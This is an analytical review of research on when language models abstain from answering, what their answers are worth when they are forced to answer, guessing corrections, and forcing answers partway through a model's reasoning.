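Gemma abstained on 383 questions when no answer was inserted. After the confident assistant turn, it still abstained on 190 of them, but it gave the inserted wrong answer to 160 and a different wrong answer to 31. The other two runs failed. None of the lost abstentions became a correct answer, which is unsurprising because the passages were the same and didn't contain one.

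### Questions with no correct option

Questions with only wrong options allow a more direct test of a model's tendency to answer, because it can't be right by luck. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. The main prompt included an instruction to abstain if no option was correct. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1 point and abstaining scored zero.

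This scoring rule doesn't make guessing foolish for a model that thinks the answer might be listed. If $p$ is the probability that its choice is right, answering has a positive expected score when

$$4p - (1-p) > 0,$$

which holds for any $p$ above 20%. A fair test therefore has to exclude questions the model couldn't solve in the first place. The study did so by also reporting results for questions that each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. On those, a model could work out the answer and see that it was missing.

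Models still chose a wrong option on 8.6% to 45.5% of these questions, with GPT-5 at 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 19.4%. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points moves the break-even probability to about 11% or 33%, but no model's rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. An instruction to abstain had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of its solved questions when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and on 9.1% when the prompt also included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was correct.

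Mathematics may be easier than other subjects because a model can calculate the answer before looking for it among the options. On a smaller set of questions from several subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The two sets also offer different numbers of options, so subject matter may not explain the whole gap.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, studied a related issue in eight recent models, using 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. In one version, the options were the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the correct one. It helps that both versions included the abstention option, because such an option can attract choices just by being listed, as Ling and colleagues found with "Unknown".

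| Model | Abstained, correct answer listed | Abstained, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. After correction for multiple comparisons, the increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. The differences between models were far larger than the effect of the missing answer. Given the same permission to abstain, Astra declined most questions and Terra declined none.

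The small average is hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't recognise the right answer can't tell when it has been removed. The published rates imply that Terra got about 52% of questions right when the answer was listed. Guessing among four substantive options can't account for that score, and Terra probably knew the answer to about a third of the questions. Yet it abstained on only 1.5% when the right answer was removed. Astra answered only 37% of the questions that had a correct option, but the same calculation implies that it got about 92% of those right. Wilcox and colleagues count its other replies as false abstentions, which is accurate in that a correct option was listed, but many could equally be honest admissions that it didn't know. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some of the apparent errors may also be faults in the answer key.

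In real use, a question with no valid answer often arises in the middle of a task. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) converts 50 industrial troubleshooting flowcharts into conversations between a machine operator and a model. On most turns, the operator reports something the flowchart covers, and the model should name the next step. On others, the operator mentions a problem the flowchart doesn't cover or asks about something unrelated. No step is correct in those cases, so the model should say the procedure doesn't cover it, pass the problem on or ask for clarification.

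The prompt contained competing instructions. The model had to suggest exactly one action per turn, and that action "MUST correspond to a node" in the flowchart, but it was also not supposed to suggest a step if the operator's report matched nothing. On the uncovered turns, the ten models named a real but inapplicable step 15.7% to 67.4% of the time, which Gil de Avalle and colleagues call "forced mapping". They invented steps much less often, 2.2% to 8.6% of the time, and abstained correctly 27.4% to 81.3% of the time.

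Gil de Avalle and colleagues roughly measured how much the demand for a step contributed by trying a second prompt on the three models that already abstained most. This prompt presented naming a step and abstaining as equal choices and gave the conditions for each.

| Model | Inapplicable step, original prompt | Inapplicable step, equal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.7% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 22.1% | 11.6% |
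| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 11.4% |

Roughly half of the errors disappeared under the new prompt, but that prompt also explained abstention more fully, so the demand for a step may not account for all of the difference. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to a bias towards completing the task. They didn't retest Qwen3 30B, which had the highest rate of these errors under the original prompt and perhaps the most room for improvement.

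Some models abstained on up to 98.5% of unrelated questions, but all of them did worse on symptoms that sounded like something in the flowchart. After a wrong reply to a report the flowchart didn't cover, models named the correct next step only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% to 85.0% in conversations without such reports. In a multi-turn test, an early forced answer may therefore lead to further errors.

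### Why fewer abstentions don't mean less uncertainty

When an order makes a model answer, the immediate result is compliance. Whether the model has also become more certain is a separate question, because the order may only have lowered its threshold for answering, as forced report does in Koriat and Goldsmith's account. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* models the probability of abstention as a logistic function of confidence and question difficulty. Leaving difficulty aside, the model is

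$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - bc)}},$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in its answer, $b$ is how sharply it responds to confidence and $a$ is its general readiness to abstain. Answering and abstaining are equally likely when $c = a/b$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a = 6$ and $b = 10$. The threshold is then 0.6, and a model with a confidence of 0.4 abstains about 88% of the time. If a new instruction lowers $a$ to 1, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the same model abstains about 5% of the time. Its confidence is still 0.4, so an evaluator would be wrong to infer from the drop in abstention that the model had become more confident.

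An order could in principle also change the model's confidence, for example by prompting it to reason for longer and find a decisive clue. Fewer abstentions would then reflect a real gain in confidence. The abstention rate can't show whether confidence rose or the threshold for answering fell, so the evaluator needs another measure of confidence.

A model's report of its own confidence may be hard to interpret. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) showed models a question together with their own earlier answer. The models rated how likely the answer was to be correct, choosing among ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate step, they either committed to the answer or abstained. The ratings tracked that choice more closely than whether the answer was right. If that link also holds when a model is ordered to commit, the model might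 report higher confidence without being any more accurate.

None of these studies recorded the model's confidence both before and after an order to answer, so the order's effect on stated confidence remains unmeasured. The multiple-choice runs by Fang and colleagues come fairly close, because their prompt required a confidence rating between 0 and 1 on every turn. But the question appeared only on the last turn, so the earlier ratings didn't refer to a definite answer. The last turn also gave a list of options rather than an order to answer.

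The order's effect on expressed uncertainty would be easy to test with multiple-choice questions. After the model abstains, the evaluator asks it for a probability for each option, gives the order, and then asks for the probabilities again. Control runs get the same two requests without the order, because asking twice may itself change the probabilities. If the order raises the probability of the chosen option from 0.4 to 0.8 and the control runs stay at 0.4, the order has raised the model's reported confidence. The evaluator can then check whether answers rated 0.8 are right about 80% of the time or still only 40%.

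## Are forced answers to declined questions better than chance?

Models forced to answer questions they first declined usually do somewhat better than blind guessing, but raw percentages are a poor measure of how much better. Ling and colleagues ordered models to answer the true/false logic questions on which they had abstained, and the models got about 66% right. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026), Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 10.94% of the factual questions it had declined, compared with 53.84% of those it answered voluntarily.

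The two results are much closer after allowing for chance and for the extra help the models had in the logic experiment. Random guessing gets 50% on true/false questions but almost nothing on questions that ask for a name, and the models in the logic experiment also had a second attempt and some encouragement. Without these adjustments, the first result seems to show that models can answer far more questions than they do, and the second that they decline for good reason.

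### An extra label that attracts abstention

Ling and colleagues took 500 questions from each of two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each question gives some facts and a hypothesis to judge. FLD's questions are computer-generated and take 1 to 20 steps of deduction, while people wrote FOLIO's shorter questions in ordinary language. Three models answered every question by choosing between "True" and "False", and again with "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in FOLIO) as a third option.

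| Model and question set | Correct, two labels | Correct, third label added | Chose the third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

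The average abstention rate was 34.5%, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Every question had a true or false answer, so each abstention was a missed chance at a correct answer. On four-option exam questions, the same addition lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and abstention never exceeded 7.4%.

Swapping "Unknown" for an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and moving the label within the list changed it by at most 4.1. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra label itself triggers much of the abstention.

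But abstention also depended on the questions. The models abstained more on problems that needed more steps. On 600 further questions whose facts really didn't settle the hypothesis, they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. The published averages imply they got about 91% right on the questions they still answered, so their abstentions fell mostly on harder ones.

Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult for them or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, because the models could answer many of these questions. But the FLD prompt had offered three options for the hypothesis: true, false or "undetermined given the facts". A model that chose "Unknown" had therefore already classified the hypothesis as undetermined,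 and its later explanation was simply consistent with that answer.

The models' written reasoning is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to identify which conclusion each piece of reasoning supported. When the models abstained, their reasoning supported the correct label in 40.6% of cases and the wrong label in 37.4%. Of the 805 pieces of reasoning that supported either label, 52.0% supported the correct one, which is about what chance would give. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the reasoning alone doesn't establish that the models had the answer.

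It is easy to read too much into such reasoning, as an example from Ling and colleagues shows. The premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, so the hypothesis "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone, and chose "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this as reasoning that had reached "False", but it showed only that the hypothesis didn't have to be true, which is also the case for every uncertain hypothesis.

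When the only labels are "True" and "False", a model forced to choose is likely to answer "False" if it can't find a proof, and that answer can be correct. Counting the true and false hypotheses among the declined questions would show how much this could have added to the 66%.

### How much did the second attempt add?

The order came as a new message in the same conversation, so the context still included the model's earlier reasoning and its choice of "Unknown". The message told the model to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and to overcome "subjective ability limits". It also said the question could be answered by reasoning, and then required "True" or "False".

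Besides removing an option, this gives the model another attempt, encourages it to be careful, and reveals that "Unknown" was wrong. In a logic problem, knowing that a proof or disproof exists is a good reason to keep looking for one. The 66% therefore measures what the models could do with this help, and they may not have had the answers when they abstained.

The original two-label run offers a partial check, because it gave the models no second attempt and no encouragement. If adding "Unknown" did not change accuracy on the questions the models still answered, the whole 19.8-point loss came from the 34.5% they declined. The models must then have answered about 57% of those declined questions correctly in the original run (19.8 / 34.5 = 0.574). The same calculation gives between 55% and 60% for each row of the table.

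The models probably beat chance by about 7 points in the original run and by 16 in the rerun, so over half of the advantage appeared only with the second attempt. This is an inference rather than a reported result, but the reasoning from the original run supports it. On the same questions, 58.2% of the reasoning that took a side pointed to the correct label.

Accuracy in the rerun varied widely, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and question set. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had the lowest accuracy, and its forced answers were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. This combination produced about a third of all the abstentions in the experiment.

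Two more reruns of the declined questions would help isolate the effect of ordering the model to choose an answer. One would repeat the request for care but keep "Unknown" available, to show how many correct answers a second attempt produces without the order. Such a comparison is needed because models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. When Ling and colleagues repeated the original three-label prompt three times, the models abstained every time on only 66.1% of the questions they had declined. The other rerun would use only the instruction "Choose True or False", with no encouragement and no claim that the question is solvable.

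A partner company hosted the tested models on its own hardware, and Ling and colleagues warn that they performed very differently from the public versions. The comparisons within the experiment still hold, but we shouldn't assume that the public GPT-5.4-nano abstains as often.

### The correction for guessing

Examiners have long had a method for removing lucky guesses from a score. As Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, the original version assumed that a person either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. If $s$ is the share of questions the person knows and $k$ is the number of options, the expected accuracy $P$ is

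$$P = s + \frac{1-s}{k}.$$

The first term covers the known answers and the second covers the lucky guesses. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

In exams, the rule usually takes the form $R - W/(k-1)$, where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The two forms are equivalent when nobody skips a question. The rule is still used for AI. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it to each question separately because the number of options varies.

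For the forced answers to true/false questions, $P = 0.66$ and $k = 2$, so

$$s = \frac{0.66 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.32.$$

On this account, the models knew roughly a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation and call 32% a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions where the model had the answer. That claim is too strong, because the 32% includes any gain from the second attempt. Using the 57.4% accuracy implied by the original run lowers the share to 15%.

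Suppose instead that a model gets 34% right on declined questions with four options. Then

$$s = \frac{0.34 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.12.$$

With only 100 answers, this estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. The standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66 / 100}$, or about 4.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 25% to 43%. Putting those limits into the formula gives a known share between zero and 24%. Narrowing that range to 5 points either side would take about 600 declined questions, and getting that many from a model that rarely abstains may require a very large test.

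More data wouldn't fix the assumption that people and models either know an answer or guess blindly. A model that knows 32% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will average 66% on true/false questions. A model that knows none for certain but has a 66% chance of getting each one right will average the same, as will one that knows half, is confidently wrong about 18% and guesses the remaining 32%. The share of answers a model knows could therefore be well above or below the 32% that the assumption implies for this score.

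The same problem arises in the four-option example, where a model that ruled out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would score 33%. The formula would estimate that it knew 11% of the answers, although it knew none. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, an older review of exam research, lists partial knowledge and the elimination of options among the factors that weaken the formula.

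People often have partial knowledge of questions they decline to answer. Frary cites studies in which examinees beat chance when they went back to questions they had skipped. Koriat and Goldsmith's students also beat chance on the multiple-choice answers they withheld, and the formula gives a known share of about 20% for them.

### Declining because the evidence is missing

Park and colleagues instead trained their model to decline when it lacked sufficient evidence. Their system searches Wikipedia up to four times, retrieving three passages per search, and then gives the passages to the model, which writes the answer. During training, the model earned a reward for a correct answer if the passages were sufficient and for answering "unknown" if they weren't.

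Park and colleagues obtained the forced answers by removing the sentence that told the model to reply "unknown" if it couldn't find the answer. This is weaker than a forced-answer directive. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results and its accuracy before this training, when it answered all the questions without documents.

| Question set | Voluntary answers | Forced answers to declined questions | Untrained model, no documents, all questions |
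|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.11% | 11.68% | 16.3% |
| TriviaQA | 72.00% | 11.22% | 42.4% |
| PopQA | 55.11% | 12.90% | 15.4% |
| HotpotQA | 52.58% | 9.98% | 18.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.14% | 20.74% | 25.2% |
| MuSiQue | 27.86% | 4.51% | 3.4% |
| Bamboogle | 56.07% | 5.56% | 10.4% |
| Average | 53.84% | 10.94% | 18.8% |

The gap between voluntary and forced answers is large in every set. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows a similar gap, averaging 47.72% on voluntary answers and 12.89% on forced ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect genuine uncertainty about the evidence. That seems right, although some of the individual figures rest on few questions. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the percentages imply that Qwen3-8B declined 18 of them and got one right when forced to answer.

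Even so, 10.94% is probably better than chance. A blind guess would hardly ever produce the right name or date, so most of the correct answers must have come from the model's memory or from clues in the documents. 2WikiMultihopQA is a partial exception because it includes yes/no questions and questions that name two candidates, which may be why its forced accuracy is the highest. The scoring also requires an exact match with the reference answer, so some of the forced answers marked wrong may have been right. When Park and colleagues used a language model as judge instead, their system's overall accuracy rose from 47.2% to 57.4%.

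If the chance level for these open questions is close to zero, the known share is about 11%. The comparable figure for the logic questions is 32% from the rerun or 15% from the original run. Most of the gap between 66% and 11% therefore comes from the chance level and the second attempt. The two experiments no longer contradict each other, but I wouldn't make much of how close 15% and 11% are, since the tasks have little in common and one of the figures is inferred.

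The remaining difference probably has to do with why the models declined. The logic problems contained all the necessary facts, so a model that tried again could find a proof it had missed. In the retrieval experiment, the documents often lacked the answer, so a model couldn't find it by thinking longer.

Accuracy on open questions isn't always so low. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models trained with different penalties for wrong answers, and another trained with no penalty, which attempted the problems the others had declined. On a set of mathematics problems, the no-penalty model solved a third of those declined by the model with a one-point penalty. These problems included all the information needed to solve them. The comparison is indirect, however, because one model declined and another answered. It shows that the problems were solvable, but not that the model that declined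 them could have solved them.

Forced answers can also beat chance and still score worse than abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a model that gets a third of the declined problems right averages $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$ points per problem. Abstaining earns zero, so the model was right to decline these problems as a group, even though it could have answered some of them correctly.

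Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured more directly how well a model's abstentions match the questions it would get wrong. They ran a test with abstention allowed, then repeated only the declined questions with a prompt that required an answer. This gave four groups of questions, based on whether the model declined and whether its answer was wrong. They estimated a rank correlation between declining and being wrong from the group sizes and an assumption about how the underlying probabilities vary together. The correlation is 1 if a model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

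Five models answering questions about Wikipedia facts tended to abstain on questions they would have got wrong, but the match was loose, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.54. The average correlation dropped from 0.48 to 0.32 when half of the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer.

### Removing the picture

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on multiple-choice questions about figures they couldn't see. When the models declined, a second prompt asked them to choose an answer based on their "best guess". GPT-5 got 25.0% of 250 questions right and GPT-5 mini got 24.5% of 475, against a chance level of about 20%.

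The paper describes the 24.5% accuracy as near-random and concludes that the models had declined because they were uncertain, not because they were too cautious about medical topics. That is broadly fair, since after correcting for guessing, the estimated share of known answers is only about 6%. But luck alone would rarely produce an accuracy this high over 475 answers, so the text of the questions probably contained a few clues. The chance level is approximate, though, and a slightly higher one would remove most of the excess over chance.

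The wording of the second prompt may have lowered these scores. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions about images without supplying the images. Some prompts didn't mention that the image was missing, while others said it was missing and asked for the best possible guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when asked to guess, although it had the same information both times. This comparison covers all questions rather than only declined ones, but it suggests that asking for a "guess" may make a model perform below its ability. The encouragement in Ling and colleagues' rerun could have raised scores instead.

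One over the number of options can also be the wrong baseline. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that four models scored between 48.2% and 67.4% on four-option reading questions without seeing the passage, while random guessing would give 25%. For the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the correction for guessing puts the share of answers it knew at 57%. Some options were presumably implausible on their face, and the model may have already known some of the answers.

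To find out whether a forced answer depends on the evidence in a dialogue, the evaluator should use the model's accuracy without that evidence as the baseline. If a medical model names the right disease 40% of the time after a long interview, and does equally well when given only the patient's age, sex and complaint, the interview has not improved its accuracy.

### Robots that could not say what went wrong

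In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) compared forced answers with a stricter baseline than random choice. They simulated a robot arm that fails at a task for a known reason. In grasp failures, the object slips because the grip is weak, the object is heavy or its surface is slippery. In detection failures, the robot can't find the object, for example because something hides it or the light is dim. Six vision-language models saw eight frames from each attempt and chose the cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

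In a second round, Pathak and Krishna removed the option to decline and added a forced-answer directive. It read, "You must choose one option even if you are uncertain," and also forbade declining. They wrote the plan for this round before running it. The table covers the three models that declined most. The baseline is the score of a program that always names the most common cause.

| Model | Failure type | Declined, first round | Correct, forced round | Always naming the most common cause |
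|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Grasp | 100% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Grasp | 100% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Grasp | 100% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Detection | 78% | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Detection | 94% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Detection | 100% | 38.9% | 30.6% |

Only Cosmos3-Nano beat the baseline, and only on detection failures, where it got 14 of 36 right compared with the baseline's 11. That difference could easily be luck. On grasp failures, all three models got 11 of 35 right. Each may have named the same cause nearly every time. If so, their answers didn't depend on the frames and were guesses in the sense used here.

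Forcing the models to answer doesn't seem to have made their answers worse. Pathak and Krishna looked at the probabilities the models had assigned to the answer options when they declined. The most probable answer was no more accurate than the later forced answer, with differences of at most 7 percentage points.

These results help interpret the logic experiment, because some of the robot models' abstentions were also artefacts of the prompt. When "cannot be determined" moved from last to first in the list, Qwen2.5-VL's abstention rate on grasp failures fell from 100% to between 3% and 6%. It then chose whichever option was second in 33 of 35 cases. So a model can abstain because of a prompt's layout and still be unable to answer correctly. Ling and colleagues were right that an extra label can inflate abstention, but only the accuracy of the forced answers can show whether the model could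 do better than chance.

Forced accuracy can be low even when the evidence is present. Pathak and Krishna trained an image classifier on detection failures, and it identified the cause 91.0% of the time, so the frames contained the information and the evaluated models failed to extract it. For grasp failures, their best image classifier reached 54.5%, but a classifier that used the robot's force and gripper measurements reached 98.6%.

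Pathak and Krishna then gave the models those measurements as ten lines of text instead of the frames, and again required an answer. Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy on grasp failures rose from 31.4% to 45.7%, while Cosmos-Reason2's fell to 28.6%. The rise is only five more correct answers out of 35, so it needs a larger test. Still, both models had declined every grasp failure when they saw only the frames, so their abstentions did not reveal that one might be able to use better evidence and the other might not.

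## Does a forced answer report a decision the model had already reached?

When a model is made to name a diagnosis, it may have settled on that diagnosis several turns earlier, or it may have had no leading candidate until prompted. The reply looks the same in both cases. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by forcing answers partway through the reasoning that many models write before they reply.

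The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), which tested whether models' written reasoning affects their answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao et al., 2026) used a version that produces a series of provisional answers.

They let the model finish reasoning and split the reasoning into sentences. Then they return to the bare question, insert the marker that closes the reasoning, and write the beginning of an answer for the model. For a multiple-choice question, the inserted text stops where the option letter belongs, and they record the letter with the highest probability. They repeat this with the first sentence of reasoning included, then the first two, and so on to the end. This gives a series $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, in which $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning and $A_n$ is the answer after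 all of it. Each forced answer comes from a fresh copy of the text, so it can't influence the next one.

Suppose the series runs C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The last change is from C to D, and the reasoning after that made no difference to the answer. The lone B is probably noise. Datta and colleagues therefore also report a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted several sentences.

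The experiments covered GPT-OSS-20B and four sizes of Qwen3 on four kinds of task. The table gives the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. The last column covers only questions on which the answer changed at least once.

| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Reasoning written after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7% | 98.8% | 41.3% |
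| Four-option exam questions | 58.6% | 67.0% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 42.6% |

Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions overall. Averaging the smoothed figures, weighted by the size of each set, gives almost the same number. The overall rate is low partly because 1,000 of the 3,500 questions are about tool choice, where the answer changed less often. On the mathematics problems alone, the answer changed about 80% of the time, or 77% after smoothing.

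The accuracy figures differ even more between tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without any reasoning, its accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points on the exam questions and 60.3 on the mathematics. Models also tend to decide later in competition mathematics than when choosing a tool. When models changed their answers on AIME 2026 problems, the last change came on average about 84% of the way through the reasoning, or 67% after smoothing.

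### Forecasts made before any reasoning

In forecasting, a model's early answer often seems to be its final one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict real events. The questions are open-ended, such as which court will hold a hearing, and most prompts in the main test set include news articles. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning block followed by the start of an answer, and compared ten such runs per question with ten in which the model reasoned freely.

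The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the test set). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test set, and by less on the other two.

Sarfati and colleagues call the forced answer a "near-exact proxy" for the committed answer and confidence. That is fair for average accuracy and confidence but too strong for individual answers, since only 67% of them matched. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. In the 8B version of the model, reasoned runs matched the most common answer to their question at most 66% of the time. A better baseline for the 67% match rate would be how often two separate batches of reasoned runs agree on their most common answer.

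An immediate answer probably does well here because the model mostly picks a candidate from the articles or from memory. When the prompt contained the correct answer, the 8B version was right 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% otherwise. More reasoning can't add an article that the prompt lacks. When the 32B model's forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not on its list of likely candidates.

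### When the answer has to be worked out

Cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy far more on problems that take many steps. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning of seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, cut it at fixed lengths and made each model answer from its own unfinished text. Runs that had finished before the cutoff kept their answers. Average accuracy was 53.4% with no reasoning, 65.5% at 500 tokens, 71.7% at 1,500 and 75.0% at 4,000, compared with 76.9% when the models finished reasoning.

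The rates behind these averages differ widely between subjects. The last column below shows the share of runs that had finished by 1,500 tokens and so never received the order, calculated by averaging the models' rates.

| Question set | Full reasoning | Forced at 1,500 tokens | Already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 88.3% | 72.9% | 36% |
| SuperGPQA (many graduate fields) | 66.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
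| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 86.1% | 84.3% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 48.9% | 47.5% | 36% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 95.1% | 94.1% | 80% |

The small loss on MedQA means little, because only a fifth of the runs received the order to answer. The comparison between GPQA-Diamond and MedXpertQA is more informative. About 64% of runs received the order on both, yet accuracy fell by 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and only 1.4 on MedXpertQA's medical ones. The medical questions probably depend more on recalling facts, which a model can do early. The models may also have lacked the knowledge to answer many of them, since they got fewer than half right even with full reasoning.

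The forced answer isn't always the best one available at the point of interruption. Wang and colleagues passed the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a model that scores a list of options without generating text. On the 6,500 runs cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the interrupted models. The gap was nearly as large when Jev and the interrupted models were given only the last 1,000 tokens. Jev may have more relevant knowledge, because it also beat the other models by a wide margin when none of them had any reasoning to work from. So the gap doesn't prove that the unfinished text contained answers that the interrupted models failed to report.

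The largest losses are in competition mathematics. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B with limits of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. If the model reached the limit without a readable answer, they closed its reasoning, inserted the start of an answer and let it write a short ending. The columns marked "no order" show its accuracy under the same total limit when they didn't force an answer.

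| Limit (tokens) | AIME, no order | AIME, forced | GPQA-Diamond, no order | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| 8,000 | 5.6% | 21.7% | 31.3% | 66.8% |
| 16,000 | 34.4% | 45.6% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| 32,000 | 65.0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| 64,000 | not available | 79.4% | 78.3% | 79.5% |

Ordering the model to answer clearly helps at low token limits, where it would otherwise usually run out of tokens before answering. But the forced answer at 4,000 tokens is a much better guide to the final score in science than in mathematics. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so correcting for guessing lowers the score at 4,000 tokens from 60.3% to about 47% and the final score from 79.5% to about 73%. The model therefore already had nearly two-thirds of its corrected final score at 4,000 tokens. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999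 and guesses rarely succeed, it had about an eighth of its final score by then.

One AIME problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and then for the sum of its thousands digit and the remaining three-digit number. The number is 5694, so the correct answer is 5 + 694 = 699. Qwen3.5-4B had set up equations for the digits but had not given an answer when it reached the limit. When forced to answer, it gave 10. The model had no solution yet, so the forced answer can't have been an early report of one.

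An early forced answer is therefore a fair indicator of the model's eventual answer when the model picks from a few candidates using facts it remembers or text in its context. This includes choosing a tool, making many kinds of forecast and answering some exam questions. An early answer is a poor indicator when the model has to calculate or derive the answer, because it hasn't yet worked through the steps.

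Training can change when a model is ready to answer. After Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B under a 4,000-token cap, it scored 34.8 percentage points higher on AIME at that limit than the original model. They then deleted the trained model's conclusion and inserted "Wait" to make it continue, the opposite of forcing an answer. With a 64,000-token limit, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem but was no more accurate on AIME. The point at which more reasoning stops improving accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

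### Having a candidate and deciding to answer

A model can have a leading candidate answer without being ready to commit to it. The inserted cues all require an answer, so they can't show whether the model would have chosen to give one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* separates having a candidate from being ready to commit by asking the same questions with and without the option to abstain.

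The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and no option to abstain. It got 63.7% right, and they calculated its confidence from the probability it assigned to the option it chose. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of those it answered right.

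GPT-4o's original choice was still its highest-ranked real option on 82.0% of questions. Its first-round confidence also predicted when it would abstain. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect on abstention that question difficulty did, or that the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia did.

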